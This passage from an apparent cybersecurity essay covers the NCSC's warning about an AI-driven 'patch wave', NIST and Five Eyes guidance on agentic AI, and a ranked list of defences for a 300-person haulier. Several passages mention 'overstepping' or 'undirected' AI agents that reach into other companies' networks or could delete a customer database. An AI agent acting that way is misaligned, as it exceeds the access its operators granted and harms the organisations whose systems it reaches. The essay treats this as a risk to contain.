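The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned of a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI tools uncover old flaws in quick succession. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* quotes its technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, on the tools' use by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", so this warning is also about people using AI tools. He wants organisations to patch internet-facing devices first and then work inwards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled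 “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* adds that they should install updates by default, except on safety-critical systems.

In Risky Business' podcast *NCSC’s Ollie Whitehouse on surviving the "bugpocalypse"*, Whitehouse argues that speed isn't enough and that organisations will also have to expose fewer systems to the internet and design their networks better. This follows from Mandiant's figure of minus seven days. A company can take a system off the internet before anyone has discovered the flaw in it, but can patch the flaw only after someone has.

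NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists the results an organisation should achieve, such as control over who can log in, and leaves the methods to the organisation. Huff and colleagues built their planning system partly because the framework doesn't rank the measures that would achieve those results. A preliminary NIST draft from December 2025 extends the framework to AI under three headings: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. An overstepping agent fits the first heading better than the third, since no adversary is using it. Such an agent is also hard to classify under NIST's older guide to risk assessment.

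On 1 May 2026, CISA, the American National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance on adopting AI agents. It is the clearest official treatment of undirected agents. NCSC-NZ's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services* describes it as covering "risks arising from agentic AI behaviour" as well as threats to the agents. Autokaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch* reproduces its central advice that organisations should assume agents "may behave unexpectedly" and put containment and the ability to reverse an agent's actions ahead of efficiency.

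The agencies therefore treat undirected agents as a danger, but one to be managed mainly by those who build and use them. The guide addresses organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). A company that finds somebody else's overstepping agent in its network has to rely on the ordinary advice about intruders, which is good on fixing the security hole but less useful for finding out whom to contact.

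### A ranking for a mid-sized company

The following order is for a company like the haulier, with 300 employees, a small technical staff, ordinary software and a few AI agents with real permissions. It puts first the measures that work against several kinds of attacker, take few hours and don't depend on guessing correctly who is attacking.

1. **Backups that an administrator's stolen password can't delete, with a practice restoration twice a year.** They limit the largest loss, whether the cause is an extortion group, an agent or a mistake. A firm whose main asset is secret information should put authentication first, because a backup can't make stolen secrets secret again.

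2. **Narrow permissions for the company's own agents.** Removing the coding agent's power to delete the customer database may take one afternoon, and nobody outside the company can do it. This falls to the bottom if the company's agents can't change anything or contact anyone. It moves to first place if an agent can reach the backups.

3. **Fewer systems on the internet, and automatic updates for those that remain.** Exploited flaws are the commonest way in, and removing a system also protects against flaws nobody has reported yet. For internal systems, the technicians can use CISA's four questions and add the likely loss. A flaw in KEV that gives total control of an exposed system goes ahead of everything else on the day it appears.

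4. **A second login factor that a caller can't talk the help desk into resetting, and credentials that expire.** Administrators and remote users come first. The gap between this item and the one above is small, and a company that still allows remote logins with only a password should swap them.

5. **Limits on outbound traffic from servers and agents.** They hamper theft, and they keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. They are in fifth place because someone has to draw up and maintain the list of permitted addresses. An agent that reads text from strangers and can also see customer data is a reason to do this in the first week.

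6. **Segmentation, beginning with the backup server and the system that assigns drivers.** Dividing a whole network can take months, but separating two servers may take days. It should rank higher where one intrusion could stop machinery or endanger people, and wherever the company can't patch an old system at all.

7. **Automated response, for steps that are cheap to undo.** An office that stands empty all weekend has good reason to want it, but somebody has to adjust the alarms first. A company that pays an outside service to watch its network at night needs it less. Published figures showing few false alarms in companies of this size would justify moving it up and letting it do more.

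8. **A few false passwords as decoys.** They take an hour to set up and seldom give false alarms, but they only reveal an intruder who is already inside, and somebody has to respond. Trials that measured how much sooner victims stopped an AI agent, and how much less they lost, could move decoys above segmentation.
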